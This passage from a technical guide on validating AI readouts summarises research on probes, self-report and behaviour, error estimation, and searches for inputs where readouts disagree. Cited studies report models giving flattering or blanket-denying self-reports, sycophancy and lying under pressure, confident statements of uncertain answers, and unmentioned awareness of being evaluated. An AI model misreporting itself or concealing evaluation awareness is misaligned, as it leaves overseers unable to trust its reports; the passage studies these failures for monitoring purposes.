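Even there, independence is a strong assumption. Suppose 70% of answers are correct, and each readout mislabels 2% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, with unrelated errors within each group. Each readout's true error rate is 10.4%, but the formula gives 8.4% because all three readouts mislabel wrong answers more often. Dawid and Skene's model can handle this, since it gives each rater a separate error rate for each category.

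A fourth readout allows a partial check of whether the errors are independent. Suppose the readouts are numbered 1 to 4 and q₁₂ is the value of 1 − 2d for readouts 1 and 2, with the other pairs labelled the same way. If the errors are independent, q₁₂ × q₃₄, q₁₃ × q₂₄ and q₁₄ × q₂₃ should be equal, apart from sampling error. If the products clearly differ, the errors are not independent. Equal products don't establish independence, because four copies of the same readout would also pass.

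*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) treats a square root that doesn't simplify, in an error rate estimated by assuming independent errors, as another warning sign. True error rates in a finite sample are ratios of whole numbers, so such a root means the errors weren't exactly independent in that sample. Chance alone will usually produce one, though, so it is a poor measure of how badly the assumption fails.

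### When the readouts share their errors

Two readouts that are wrong on exactly the same inputs have a disagreement rate of zero, whatever their error rate, even 100%. If three readouts are each wrong on 20% of answers, they seem more accurate the more their errors overlap, because they disagree less often.

| Both readouts in a pair are wrong on | The pair disagrees on | Error rate from the formula | True error rate |
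|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 32% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| 15% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

In the opening section's invented table of 1,000 answers, the self-report is the model's endorsement of an answer. If the probe also tracks endorsement, and the model relies on the answers it endorses, then the probe, behaviour and self-report agree on every answer but are all wrong about correctness in the same 50 conflict cases.

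A probe and a self-report from the same model are especially likely to share errors, because both depend on the same activations. Lu's finding that correctness probes often follow endorsement makes shared errors even more likely. Adding a second language model may not help much. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* notes that language models share training data, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment procedures, so their errors can be related in any way. Instead of assuming that errors are independent, the paper derives ranges rather than single estimates.

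Platanios and colleagues found that classifiers made overlapping errors even when they used different evidence. They studied NELL, a system that learned to sort noun phrases into categories such as rivers and beverages. One classifier used the noun phrase's spelling, and others used the adjectives, verbs or phrases found near it on web pages. The researchers checked their estimates of the classifiers' error rates against roughly 20,000 labelled examples per category. When they assumed that three of the classifiers made independent errors, their estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range. Pairs of classifiers were wrong together about nine times as often as independent ones would have been, despite a lot of work to make them independent.

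Their main method relaxes the independence assumption. Many sets of error rates fit the observed agreement, and the method picks the set closest to independence. With four classifiers on the NELL data, it was off by 0.49 points. On a harder task, matching brain scans to passages from a novel, it was off by 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 points with eight. But it can't detect an error that every readout shares. If the readouts never disagree, the solution closest to independence is an error rate of zero.

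The developer needs human labels for some of the cases where probes, behaviour and self-report agree, as well as for the cases where they disagree. If people check the shared answer in 300 randomly chosen cases of agreement and find no mistakes, the error rate across all such cases is probably below 1%.

### How well self-report predicts behaviour

Several studies from 2026 compare models' self-reports with their behaviour. Most give their results as correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

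In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) aimed to test self-report fairly. Earlier studies used personality questionnaires written for people, so their poor results might only have meant that human traits don't suit language models. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers yielded five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. Three language models rated all of the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

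On average, self-reports correlated with human ratings at 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The human ratings were noisy, but they correlated at 0.51 with the ratings from the language models, so noise doesn't explain the weak correlation with self-reports. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, meaning how cautious a model is and how readily it refuses. People's ratings were most reliable for this trait, yet their correlation with self-reports was −0.14. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's self-report put it slightly below average in guardedness, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

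Repeating the questions wouldn't have exposed the problem, since each model's answers were very stable from run to run. Using a language model to score the behaviour wouldn't have exposed it either. For responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, self-report had a correlation of 0.53 with the language-model ratings but 0.18 with the human ones. The association with the language-model ratings remained after controlling for length and formatting. The evidence for a difference between the two correlations is a single test with p = 0.04 and only 25 models, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, self-report and the language-model ratings share an error.

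Contreras compared models with one another, while Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's self-report can identify the situations in which that model behaves worse. They used nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules during a task. In the sycophancy evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject after the user objected, then asked the model to predict those rates. They tested nine models from six labs, and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning.

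| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Direct self-report, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Paired comparison: which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour | 0.22 |
| Self-prediction after the model has seen the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
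| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Direct self-report fails partly because of blanket denial. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a 0% rate of giving in for every subject, and a constant prediction scores zero in this study. Paired comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't require the model to state a rate that reflects badly on it. Its result of 0.22 is still weak, and part of it may come from the model's general knowledge about AI assistants.

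The other rows suggest that most of the useful information is general. Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking about the model itself, and other models' answers worked better than the model's own. Asking about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, direct self-reports were 0.15 lower on a 0-to-1 scale than reports about agents in general. The three frontier models were not detectably better at direct self-report than the smaller ones, but the interval was too wide to rule out a small improvement.

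Part of the mismatch arises because behaviour depends on the setting. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,200 scenarios for *Your LLM, Your Style* in which a model has to choose between two reasonable courses of action, covering 20 patterns such as financial risk-taking and obedience. Questionnaire scores differed from the choices by 22.7 percentage points on average, but the choices also varied with the model's role. Profiles from two halves of the scenarios within one kind of setting had a correlation of 0.93, while the correlation between first-person decisions and carrying out a task was 0.63. A behavioural test should therefore resemble the setting in which the developer will use the readout. For example, a model that doubts 197 in a quiz might still pass it on in the middle of a long spreadsheet.

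### Where self-report carried information

Self-report had some value in each study that looked for it. Contreras found a correlation of 0.40 for verbosity, about 71% of the maximum that measurement noise allows, but the interval includes zero. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words in a reply (0.12) and may instead relate to preambles and unrequested offers of help.

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model's predictions of its own behaviour improve a forecast based on other models' behaviour. When the model had seen the exact test questions, its predictions improved the forecast slightly, with a partial correlation of 0.12 and an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. The gain came mainly from sycophancy (0.21) and an evaluation of demographic bias (0.15). The gain might reflect a better reading of the questions rather than self-knowledge.

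In Martorell and Bianchi's study, the wellbeing rating was positively associated with the earlier probe score in all eight models, significantly so in six. When the researchers pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model produced its rating, the rating shifted the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. The ratings therefore depend on something inside the model, but not very specifically, since a rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with the probes for the other three concepts in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

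Most of this evidence concerns moods and general tendencies, so the low correlations don't show how well a model can judge whether its answer is correct. A model asked about a sum can redo it, so its verdict may be right most of the time without any insight into its own state. Confident statements can still mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

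### A comparison in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 compares probes directly with self-report. Anthropic ran automated interviews with Mythos 5 about its circumstances, asked it to rate its sentiment from 1 to 7, and compared these ratings with 57 emotion probes. The strongest correlations were 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated". Anthropic also examined the transcripts in which ratings and probes differed most and found no clear trend. It found no cases in which the model's output seemed to suppress an internal state, but added that it would need to understand the probes better to be confident of this.

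These correlations probably overstate the agreement. They are the largest of 57, and Anthropic took the probe scores on the turn in which the model gave its rating, after the question had been asked. Martorell and Bianchi found inflated agreement at that same position. The card also contains direct evidence that wording affects the probes, since the emotion scores became more positive when the prompt introduced the questions as an interview by Anthropic's model welfare team.

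Mythos 5's answers repeatedly included requests to check its self-reports against its internal states. Such checks could reveal things that self-report alone would miss. For example, another part of the card reports that Anthropic's monitoring of activations found signs that the model was aware of being evaluated or graded, which the model didn't always mention in its output.

### Reading the pattern

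When three yes/no readouts disagree, two give the same label and one differs. The majority isn't necessarily right, because the two that agree may share an error. A disagreement on one input is weak evidence about the readouts in general, so the table describes patterns that recur over many inputs.

| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| All three agree | The readouts may be right, or they may share a rival concept such as endorsement. Labels for a random sample of these cases can distinguish the two. |
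| The probe differs from behaviour and self-report | The probe may follow a rival concept or have a badly set threshold. It may also be detecting errors that the model endorses and acts on, which is what a correctness probe is for. |
| Self-report differs from the probe and behaviour | The self-report may be generic, flattering or sensitive to wording. A paired comparison or a question about AI agents in general may work better. |
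| Behaviour differs from the probe and self-report | The task may measure something else, such as obedience to a format, or the model may act differently in that setting. The probe and self-report may also both follow endorsement. |
| Each readout is the odd one out about equally often | All three may be noisy, or the definition of the concept may leave too many cases unclear. |
| The readouts agree on ordinary inputs but split on conflict cases | At least one readout tracks a rival concept. The labels on the conflict cases show which. |
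| The probe agrees with self-report only after the self-report question | The question has changed the activations, so the agreement says little about the state before it. |
| Self-report gives the same label every time | It carries no information about which inputs are positive. Its disagreement with the probe only measures how often the probe gives the other label. |

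## Compare how the model and people relate concepts to each other

The checks so far test one concept at a time, and a model can pass them while relating that concept to others in ways people don't. For example, a language model might correctly sort every article it is given as enthusiastic or flat, but write less honestly when asked for an enthusiastic article. A test that only records whether an article is enthusiastic or flat will miss this side effect.

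Training can also introduce side effects like this. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model edits its own answers to fit written principles, and the developer then trains it on the edited answers, so the model also learns any other changes the editing introduced.

For the concept "this answer is correct", related concepts to check include "confidently worded", "detailed" and "agrees with the user". People know that a correct answer can be hesitant. If asking a model for correct answers has almost the same effect as asking for confident ones, the developer has a rival concept to test, possibly one they hadn't already listed.

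### The thesaurus error detector

*Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) introduces the thesaurus error detector (TED), a method for making this comparison. A thesaurus here is a table that marks pairs of phrases as similar, dissimilar or neither. TED builds one thesaurus from the model and another from human expectations, then looks for disagreements between them.

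The first step is to encode what a phrase does to the model's output. Take a plain prompt x, such as "write an article about cats", and add the phrase w, "enthusiastic". The model writes an article, o_w. The researchers then go back to the plain prompt and calculate how its internal representation would have to change to make that same enthusiastic article more likely:

e(w) = ∇ log p(o_w | x)

Here p(o_w | x) is the probability of the enthusiastic article given the plain prompt. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change that raises the log of this probability fastest. Jones and colleagues compute the gradient with respect to the embedding of one token in the prompt (the list of numbers that represents the token as it enters the network). They average the result over 100 prompts, without needing human labels.

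Next, they compare phrases by the cosine similarity of their gradients. For Llama 3 8B, a pair counts as similar at 0.98 or above and as dissimilar below −0.5. For Mistral 7B, the cutoffs are 0.93 and −0.1. They chose the most extreme cutoffs that still left some pairs, so "similar" is relative to each model.

For the human table, annotators imagined asking someone to make a text clearer, for example, and getting back one that was more existential. They marked the change as expected, unexpected or neither. Ten annotators covered the 1,260 pairs, out of 27,084 possible, that the models' tables had marked as similar or dissimilar. Three people labelled each pair, and it stayed in the table only if they agreed. The researchers also built a cheaper reference by asking GPT-4 similar questions.

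The tables can clash in two ways:

- **Unexpected side effect:** the two phrases act alike on the model, but people don't expect one to bring the other. For example, a request for a "light-hearted" text produces an "insulting" one.
- **Inadequate update:** people expect one phrase to bring the other, but the two act differently on the model. For example, a request for a "thorough" text doesn't make it more "detailed".

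A clash is only a prediction, so the last step tests it on actual outputs. The model responds to 100 new prompts with and without the phrase. GPT-4 receives each pair of responses in random order and picks the one with more of the second quality. The success rate is the share of prompts on which the predicted change occurs.

### What TED found

Jones and colleagues tested two tasks. In the editing task, the model revised its own answers to ethical questions, using phrases that included 27 from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. In the writing task, it wrote articles, letters, memos and similar pieces. The baseline uses only the human table, not the gradients. It tests random pairs that people consider unexpected (or expected, for inadequate updates). The results table gives average success rates with the human reference.

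| Task and model | Side effects: baseline | Side effects: TED | Inadequate updates: baseline | Inadequate updates: TED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, Mistral 7B | 44.0% | 71.0% | 10.9% | 30.4% |
| Editing, Llama 3 8B | 43.2% | 85.6% | 14.1% | 61.5% |
| Writing, Mistral 7B | 36.6% | 66.5% | 6.6% | 29.8% |
| Writing, Llama 3 8B | 48.1% | 79.7% | 12.2% | 28.0% |

The gradients clearly help predict side effects. They came from the editing task but also worked on the writing task. The evidence on inadequate updates is much weaker, since the 61.5% for Llama 3 comes from two pairs of phrases and the 28.0% from three.

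A success rate of 50% is weak evidence that a phrase has an effect. The judge picks one of two responses, so a phrase with no effect would score about 50% if the judge never abstained. Success rates near 100% are much stronger evidence.

For example, when Llama 3 8B wrote enthusiastic pieces, GPT-4 judged them more dishonest than the plain versions on 97% of prompts. In one case, the plain article described the James Webb Space Telescope in ordinary terms, while the enthusiastic one claimed that the telescope had found water vapour in the Martian atmosphere, "a major breakthrough in the search for extraterrestrial life".

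The 97% needs some qualification:

- It is a comparison, so it doesn't mean that 97% of the articles were dishonest in any absolute sense.
- The prompts for this task also told the model to make the text "maximally" enthusiastic, which practically invites exaggeration.
- No human annotator was involved in this result. It comes from the run in which GPT-4 supplied the reference, and GPT-4 also judged the outputs.

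GPT-4's reference had obvious mistakes. In the same run, it led TED to list more "terse" text as an unexpected side effect of "brief", with a success rate of 97%. GPT-4 did better as a judge. On 200 comparisons covering two pairs of phrases, it matched the majority of three annotators 84% of the time, while individual annotators matched that majority 91% of the time.

Llama 3 8B dates from 2024, Mistral 7B is slightly older, and both are small, so current models may not have the same clashes. Developers can rerun the procedure on any model whose gradients they can compute.

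### Comparing a model's confusions with a human hierarchy

TED covers phrases that can be used in a prompt. For a classifier, the relations between concepts can be seen in which concepts it confuses. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) compares these confusions with an existing human hierarchy, such as a medical coding system or a dictionary of word relations.

The model assigns a probability to each specific class, and the method adds these up through the hierarchy. For example, the probability of "flower" is the sum of the probabilities of poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower. If the model has learned the human grouping, most of its uncertainty should disappear one level up, because it will confuse a rose with a tulip rather than with a motorcycle.

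The worked example uses a small image classifier and CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes grouped under 20 broader headings. Boggust and colleagues show three images on which the classifier's probabilities split roughly 60/20/20. Judging by the probabilities alone, the classifier looks equally uncertain about all three. We can measure the spread with entropy, H = −Σ v log₂ v, which is zero when all the probability falls on one concept. The figures below assume an exact 60/20/20 split, with the 60% on "shark" in the second row.

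| Where the probability falls | Entropy over classes | Entropy one level up | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | 1.37 bits | 0 | 100% |
| Shark, whale and dolphin | 1.37 bits | 0.97 bits | 29% |
| Three classes under three unrelated headings | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits | 0% |

The first image shows a harmless confusion between species. The third indicates a problem, and Boggust and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be grouping things by colour, since elephants and mushrooms are both grey. The shark is harder to judge because the hierarchy puts sharks under fish, and whales and dolphins under aquatic mammals, but they all look much the same in a photograph 32 pixels wide.

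The method has three measures:

- **Abstraction match** is the drop in entropy from one level to the next, averaged over many inputs. On images of people, 74% of the classifier's uncertainty disappeared at the heading "people".
- **Concept co-confusion** measures how evenly the model splits its probability between two concepts. A 60/40 split scores 0.97 and a 90/10 split 0.47, with 1 as the maximum. In language models asked to complete sentences about people's jobs, "lawyer" and "painter" scored surprisingly high.
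- **Subgraph preference** is the share of inputs on which the top-scoring concept in one part of the hierarchy beats the top-scoring concept in another. An existing test compared one specific place name with one general one, and BERT-large, an older language model, preferred the specific name 42% of the time. When the comparison took in all the more specific and more general answers, the figure was 97%.

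Across the whole image set, nearly half of the classifier's decisions settled on one class or one heading, but only 18% of its mistakes did, so most mistakes crossed the human categories.

The method's main weakness as a correctness monitor is that it depends on the model being uncertain. If a model puts nearly all its probability on the wrong answer 197 for 14 × 14, there is almost no confusion to analyse. Boggust and colleagues suggest reading the relations between concepts from the model's internal representations instead.

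*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for word meaning, using people's ratings of 360 words on 32 scales. It compares the correlation between two scales in the survey with the cosine similarity between the matching directions inside the model. It also pushes the model along one direction and measures how far it moves along the others. The survey correlations give a graded human reference, which is more useful than a list of pairs marked expected or unexpected.

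*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared how ten rating dimensions related to one another in people and in models. Twenty people rated 766 words on these dimensions, and so did five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, whose ratings were taken from their output. Larger models were more similar to people, but size explained only 16% of the variation in similarity, and the improvement was uneven across dimensions.

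### Finding a concept through its relations

Relations between concepts can also be used to find a concept in a model. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team in a winter 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, proposed listing the relations that a concept must satisfy, then searching the activations for a feature that satisfies them. A feature here is a simple function of the activations, such as a probe's score. With this method, a developer could look for what a model believes without needing labels for its beliefs.

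Hänni compares this to a technique from philosophy called Ramsification. One takes a theory's statements, such as "electrons have charge" and "electrons cause lightning", treats their terms as undefined, and gives the terms whatever meanings make the most statements true. Human language allows many contrived meanings that would fit, so Hänni proposes searching only the features that a trained network has already learned, hoping that most of these are sensible concepts.

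The main example is a 2022 method by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt, which looks for truth using two relations. A statement Q and its negation should have scores that add up to 1, and one of the two scores should be close to 0. For a candidate feature f, we can write these as a penalty to minimise:

L = [1 − f(Q) − f(not Q)]² + [min(f(Q), f(not Q))]²

The search adjusts f until the total penalty over many statements is low. Hänni reports that the feature this method found was "pretty correlated with ground truth".

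But several quite different features can have a low penalty:

- **Falsehood.** If f satisfies both relations, so does 1 − f. At least one label is needed to tell them apart.
- **Exaggerated scores.** Moving every score away from 0.5, so that 0.7 becomes 0.9 and 0.3 becomes 0.1, keeps the sums at 1 and lowers the penalty. The scores therefore can't be read as probabilities.
- **The last word.** The original method used questions followed by "Yes" or "No". A feature that detects whether the text ends in "Yes" fits perfectly. Burns and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average activations for each ending.
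- **Endorsement.** Suppose a model endorses "14 × 14 is 197" at 0.86 and its negation at 0.14. The scores add up to 1, and the penalty is only 0.14², or about 0.02. If the model were completely sure of its mistake, the penalty would be zero.

Endorsement isn't a failure for Hänni, who wants to know what the model believes, but it is for a correctness monitor.

Adding more relations helps in some subjects. Hänni suggests using the rules of logic, so that if P is true and P implies Q, then Q must score as true. In arithmetic, enough rules and axioms would eventually expose 197 as wrong, because they prove that the answer is 196. But a false belief about who played a part in a film breaks no rule of logic. For facts like this, a consistent set of mistakes satisfies the relations as well as the truth does.

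The same problem affects the search for a model's goals. A model's expected utility for a gamble is the average of its utilities for the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. But the expectation of any other quantity, such as rainfall, follows the same rule, so finding a quantity in the model that follows it doesn't show that the quantity is utility.

Hänni also warns against adding too many relations to the list, because if one holds for people's concept but not for the model's, the search may be for something that doesn't exist. The post presents a framework and proposes new experiments, which the team had not yet run.

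### Whose relations serve as the reference

Both TED and abstraction alignment count any departure from the human reference as a mismatch, so a narrow or careless reference produces false alarms.

TED's human table came from ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The instructions told them to count any change that makes a text worse, such as making it insulting, as unexpected. Their answers therefore reflect disapproval as well as expectation. A worker who expects a "humorous" edit to offend somebody would still have to mark that change as unexpected. Llama 3 8B, one of the two models under test, also generated the definitions shown to the workers, which could bias the human table towards that model's usage.

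Other references are old. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares models with human categories using data that psychologists collected in the 1970s, and lists its focus on English as a limitation. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that formal hierarchies favour knowledge that is easy to formalise and can entrench a dominant view. Some of their structure is also arbitrary. For example, CIFAR-100 splits vehicles across two headings because each heading must contain exactly five classes.

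A second language model used in place of people to get a broader reference can reproduce their scores on ordinary texts and still relate the concepts differently. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), GPT-5 and human annotators rated how subjective texts were. Their ratings correlated at 0.59 to 0.80, about as well as the annotators' ratings correlated with one another, but people gave weight to informal tone while GPT-5 relied more on content.

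It is better to recruit people who resemble the system's users and to keep their disagreements in the data. TED discards any pair on which its three annotators disagree. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tests language models on the ordinary meaning of words, instead compares the model's output with the share of people who gave each answer. With this comparison, if people split evenly on a pair, neither answer from the model counts as a clash.

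### Telling an error from an ordinary implication

Some concepts are linked by what the words mean or by how the world is. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that sentiment and toxicity may be inherently linked, because toxic text usually has negative sentiment. It also mentions an earlier finding that pushing a model towards positive sentiment makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. It is much harder to argue that this second link is part of what "positive" means.

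*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that pushing a model along one axis of cultural values also moved it along a second, by roughly three-quarters as much. But the two axes correlate at 0.47 across countries in the World Values Survey, so some of the link in the model may reflect how people's values go together. Comparing the two figures can't show how much of the link this explains, because they measure different things.

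TED leaves this question open by design. It tests whether the model does what the person giving the prompt expects, not whether the side effect is a reasonable implication of the phrase. The result for "enthusiastic" could be a fault in Llama 3 or an accurate imitation of how people write when told to be as enthusiastic as possible.

Asking annotators both whether they would expect a change and whether they would accept it would help to separate expected changes from acceptable ones. Annotators may expect exaggeration in an enthusiastic article but still find it unacceptable, in which case the developer should change the instruction or train the model on articles that are both enthusiastic and honest.

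The second control is to give people the same writing task. If human writers also overstate, the link comes from the instruction rather than the model. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) plans a similar control for its study of how Claude Haiku turns words like "slightly" into numbers. If people also don't clearly distinguish these words, the model may only be reflecting the vagueness of English.

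The strength of the link between two concepts matters, as well as whether a link exists. In the opening section's invented table of 1,000 answers, correctness and endorsement correlate at 0.88. A perfect readout of correctness should therefore correlate with endorsement at 0.88, while a readout that follows endorsement exactly would correlate at 1. But a noisy readout of endorsement could also correlate at 0.88, so a developer who suspects that the readout follows endorsement still has to test it on answers where correctness and endorsement conflict.

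## Search for inputs on which the readouts disagree

A search can find conflict cases that nobody thought of, whereas cases built by hand only cover the rival concepts that somebody has listed. The developer takes two readouts of the same concept, searches for inputs to which they give incompatible labels, and asks people which label is right. At least one readout is wrong on every such input, so the search itself needs no labels, and people judge only the few inputs it finds.

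The method comes from research on human vision. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) wanted to find out which image classifiers work most like people, but nearly all of them label ordinary pictures as people do, though their reasons may differ. For example, a classifier could separate pets from wild animals by detecting which camera took the photo, since owners mostly use phones and wildlife photographers don't. The researchers therefore created images on which the classifiers disagree, called controversial stimuli.

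### The algorithm

Suppose the aim is an image that classifier A labels as a 7 and classifier B labels as a 3. Each classifier gives a separate probability for each digit, so it can detect both digits or neither. The score to maximise is

c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability, according to A, that the image contains a 7. Because c is the smallest of the four terms, it is high only when A is confident of a 7 and rules out a 3 while B does the opposite.

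1. Put the classifiers' probabilities on a comparable scale, since many networks are overconfident.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Calculate how a change to each pixel would affect the score, and shift the pixels in the direction that raises it. Repeat until the score stops rising.
4. If the score is below 0.85, start again from new noise, up to five times. Discard any image that stays below 0.75.
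5. Show the remaining images to people, mixed with ordinary ones, and ask how likely it is that each digit is present.
6. Correlate each classifier's probabilities with each person's ratings, and average over people.

In step 3, Golan and colleagues used a smoothed version of the minimum, which is easier to maximise. They recommend starting from noise so that any digit people recognise in the final image must come from the classifiers rather than the starting image.

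People also disagree with one another, so even a perfect classifier would not reach a correlation of 1. The researchers estimated a realistic ceiling by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's.

The score is simpler for two yes/no correctness readouts. If readouts A and B give probabilities p_A and p_B that an answer is correct, the score for A accepting it and B rejecting it is min(p_A, 1 − p_B). For example, the score is 0.8 when p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.2. Swapping A and B gives the score for the opposite disagreement.

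### What the image experiments found

The first experiment compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits. Thirty people rated 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of classifiers, along with 100 ordinary digits. Analysis by Synthesis matched people's ratings best. It learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model best explains the image. Classifiers trained only to assign labels did significantly worse, and all nine fell short of the ceiling. But on the ordinary digits, Analysis by Synthesis matched people less well than the label-only classifiers did.

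The second experiment used seven classifiers of small photographs and 60 people. A hybrid, trained both to assign labels and to model realistic images, came first overall, but a different classifier again came first on the ordinary photographs. The classifier that ranks first in a search like this can therefore be worse for everyday use.

In an experiment close to a comparison of probes, Golan and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers for digits to the activations at different layers of one image network. They then searched for images that one layer's classifier labelled as a 3 and another's as a 7. The resulting images didn't look like digits. This was a judgement by eye, without a human experiment, but it shows that readouts of the same network can confidently disagree about an image that contains neither digit.

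### Sentences and faces

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues extended the method to text in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022). They compared nine language models, from a table of two-word frequencies to GPT-2, and asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they were more likely to encounter.

On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models didn't differ significantly in accuracy, and even the frequency table did quite well. The researchers then searched a collection of real sentences for pairs that two models ranked in opposite order. On these pairs, GPT-2 predicted people's choices better than every other model except RoBERTa, another neural network.

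They also wrote new sentences by computer. Starting from a natural sentence n, the search looks for a sentence s that solves

minimise log p_reject(s), subject to log p_accept(s) ≥ log p_accept(n)

The new sentence should become as unlikely as possible under one model without becoming less likely under the other. The search picks a position in the sentence, looks through a vocabulary of 29,157 words for the replacement that most lowers the sentence's probability under the first model, and moves to another position. It stops after eight failed replacements in a row. On pairs of these synthetic sentences, the three weakest models predicted people's choices correctly much less often than the 50% expected by chance.

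People also compared natural sentences with their altered versions. Overall they preferred the originals, even when the model under test rated the altered sentences at least as likely. For example, the search changed "This is why I will never understand boys" to "This is why I will never kiss boys". RoBERTa gave the two sentences almost the same probability, but all ten people chose the original.

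A smaller experiment in the same study, the most useful one for diagnosing a readout fault, compared two ways of calculating a sentence's probability from the same network. A common shortcut predicts each word from all the others and adds up the log probabilities. The researchers' own method fills in the words one at a time, in many random orders. The shortcut did at least as well on random sentences. The researchers then used three networks to search for sentences on which the two calculations disagreed, and showed 30 people 40 pairs per network. With RoBERTa, the shortcut rated "Stravinsky cupboard nanny contented burglar babysitting unsupervised bathtub" as much more likely than "In most other high priority packages were affected", but all 30 people chose the second sentence. Both calculations used the same network, so the fault was in the shortcut.

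In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to judgements of how similar faces are, where there are no labels to compare. They used six networks with the same architecture but different training. They treated each network in turn as the true model of human judgement, and adjusted the faces to increase its lead over the best of the others in predicting those judgements.

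Three groups of 30 people arranged pairs of faces from "identical" to "maximally different". One group saw random pairs, one saw pairs chosen to cover the whole range evenly, and one saw controversial pairs. On the random and evenly spaced pairs, no network was significantly better than all the others. On the controversial pairs, one network beat the other five, and it did so again on a second controversial set. This network had learned to recover the settings that a graphics program used to draw a face. The same program drew the test faces, which may have given the network an advantage.

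The evenly spaced pairs didn't distinguish the six networks, but they would have seemed like a good test because people's answers were very consistent and every network came close to the ceiling. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) have since compared six face networks on random and controversial pairs with 864 participants.

### Three ways to run the search

The option that takes the least effort is to rank a large pool of existing inputs by how much the readouts disagree. If both readouts are probes, they can score an answer while the model processes it, with almost no extra compute. A self-report requires one more question per answer, and a behavioural test requires a whole task. The inputs are real, and the developer knows how many were searched. However, the pool may not contain the disagreement that matters, especially if the inputs come from last year's users.

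A language model can also write the candidate inputs. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this to find problems in the written guidelines that AI companies use to train their models. They compared the behaviour of different models, but the procedure would also work for comparing readouts of one model. Three models wrote requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. One request was for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve a company's IT costs. Adding versions of each request that leaned towards one value or the other brought the total to over 410,000.

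Twelve models responded to the requests. Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, then rated how strongly each response favoured each value, from 0 to 6. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each value and used the larger one as their measure of disagreement. They kept requests that scored at least 1.5 and reduced the number of near-duplicates.

The disagreements did point to problems. All five OpenAI models were flagged under OpenAI's published guidelines on 5.1% of the requests on which they disagreed strongly, compared with 1.1% of randomly chosen requests. But the three judges were language models, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time, so people would still need to check the flagged cases. Generated candidates also have gaps, because each of the three writers favoured certain topics and they often refused to write about sensitive ones.

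The most compute-intensive option is to optimise the input directly. For text, this means replacing words, as in the sentence study. The developer should change the text and let the model compute the activations, because directly edited activations may not correspond to any possible text.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, show how to maximise disagreement when only the readouts' scores are available. Their search adjusts the settings of an image generator. In each round it scores 22 candidates with both classifiers and shifts towards the settings that produced the most disagreement. A run can last 500 rounds, or 11,000 candidates. That is practical for image classifiers and probes, but not for a behavioural test that takes a minute per candidate.

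| Method | Cost | Realism | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank a pool of natural inputs | One score per readout for each input | High | Anything rare in the pool or absent from it |
| Generate candidates with a language model | Writing each candidate as well as scoring it | Usually readable, but shaped by the writer's habits | Topics that the writer avoids or refuses |
| Optimise inputs directly | Up to thousands of scores for each finished input | Often poor without constraints | Disagreements that the search can't reach from its starting point |

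It makes sense to start with the pool, then generate more candidates on the topics where the readouts disagreed. Direct optimisation is most worthwhile when the readout will itself be optimised against, for example as a reward in training.

### Training probes to disagree

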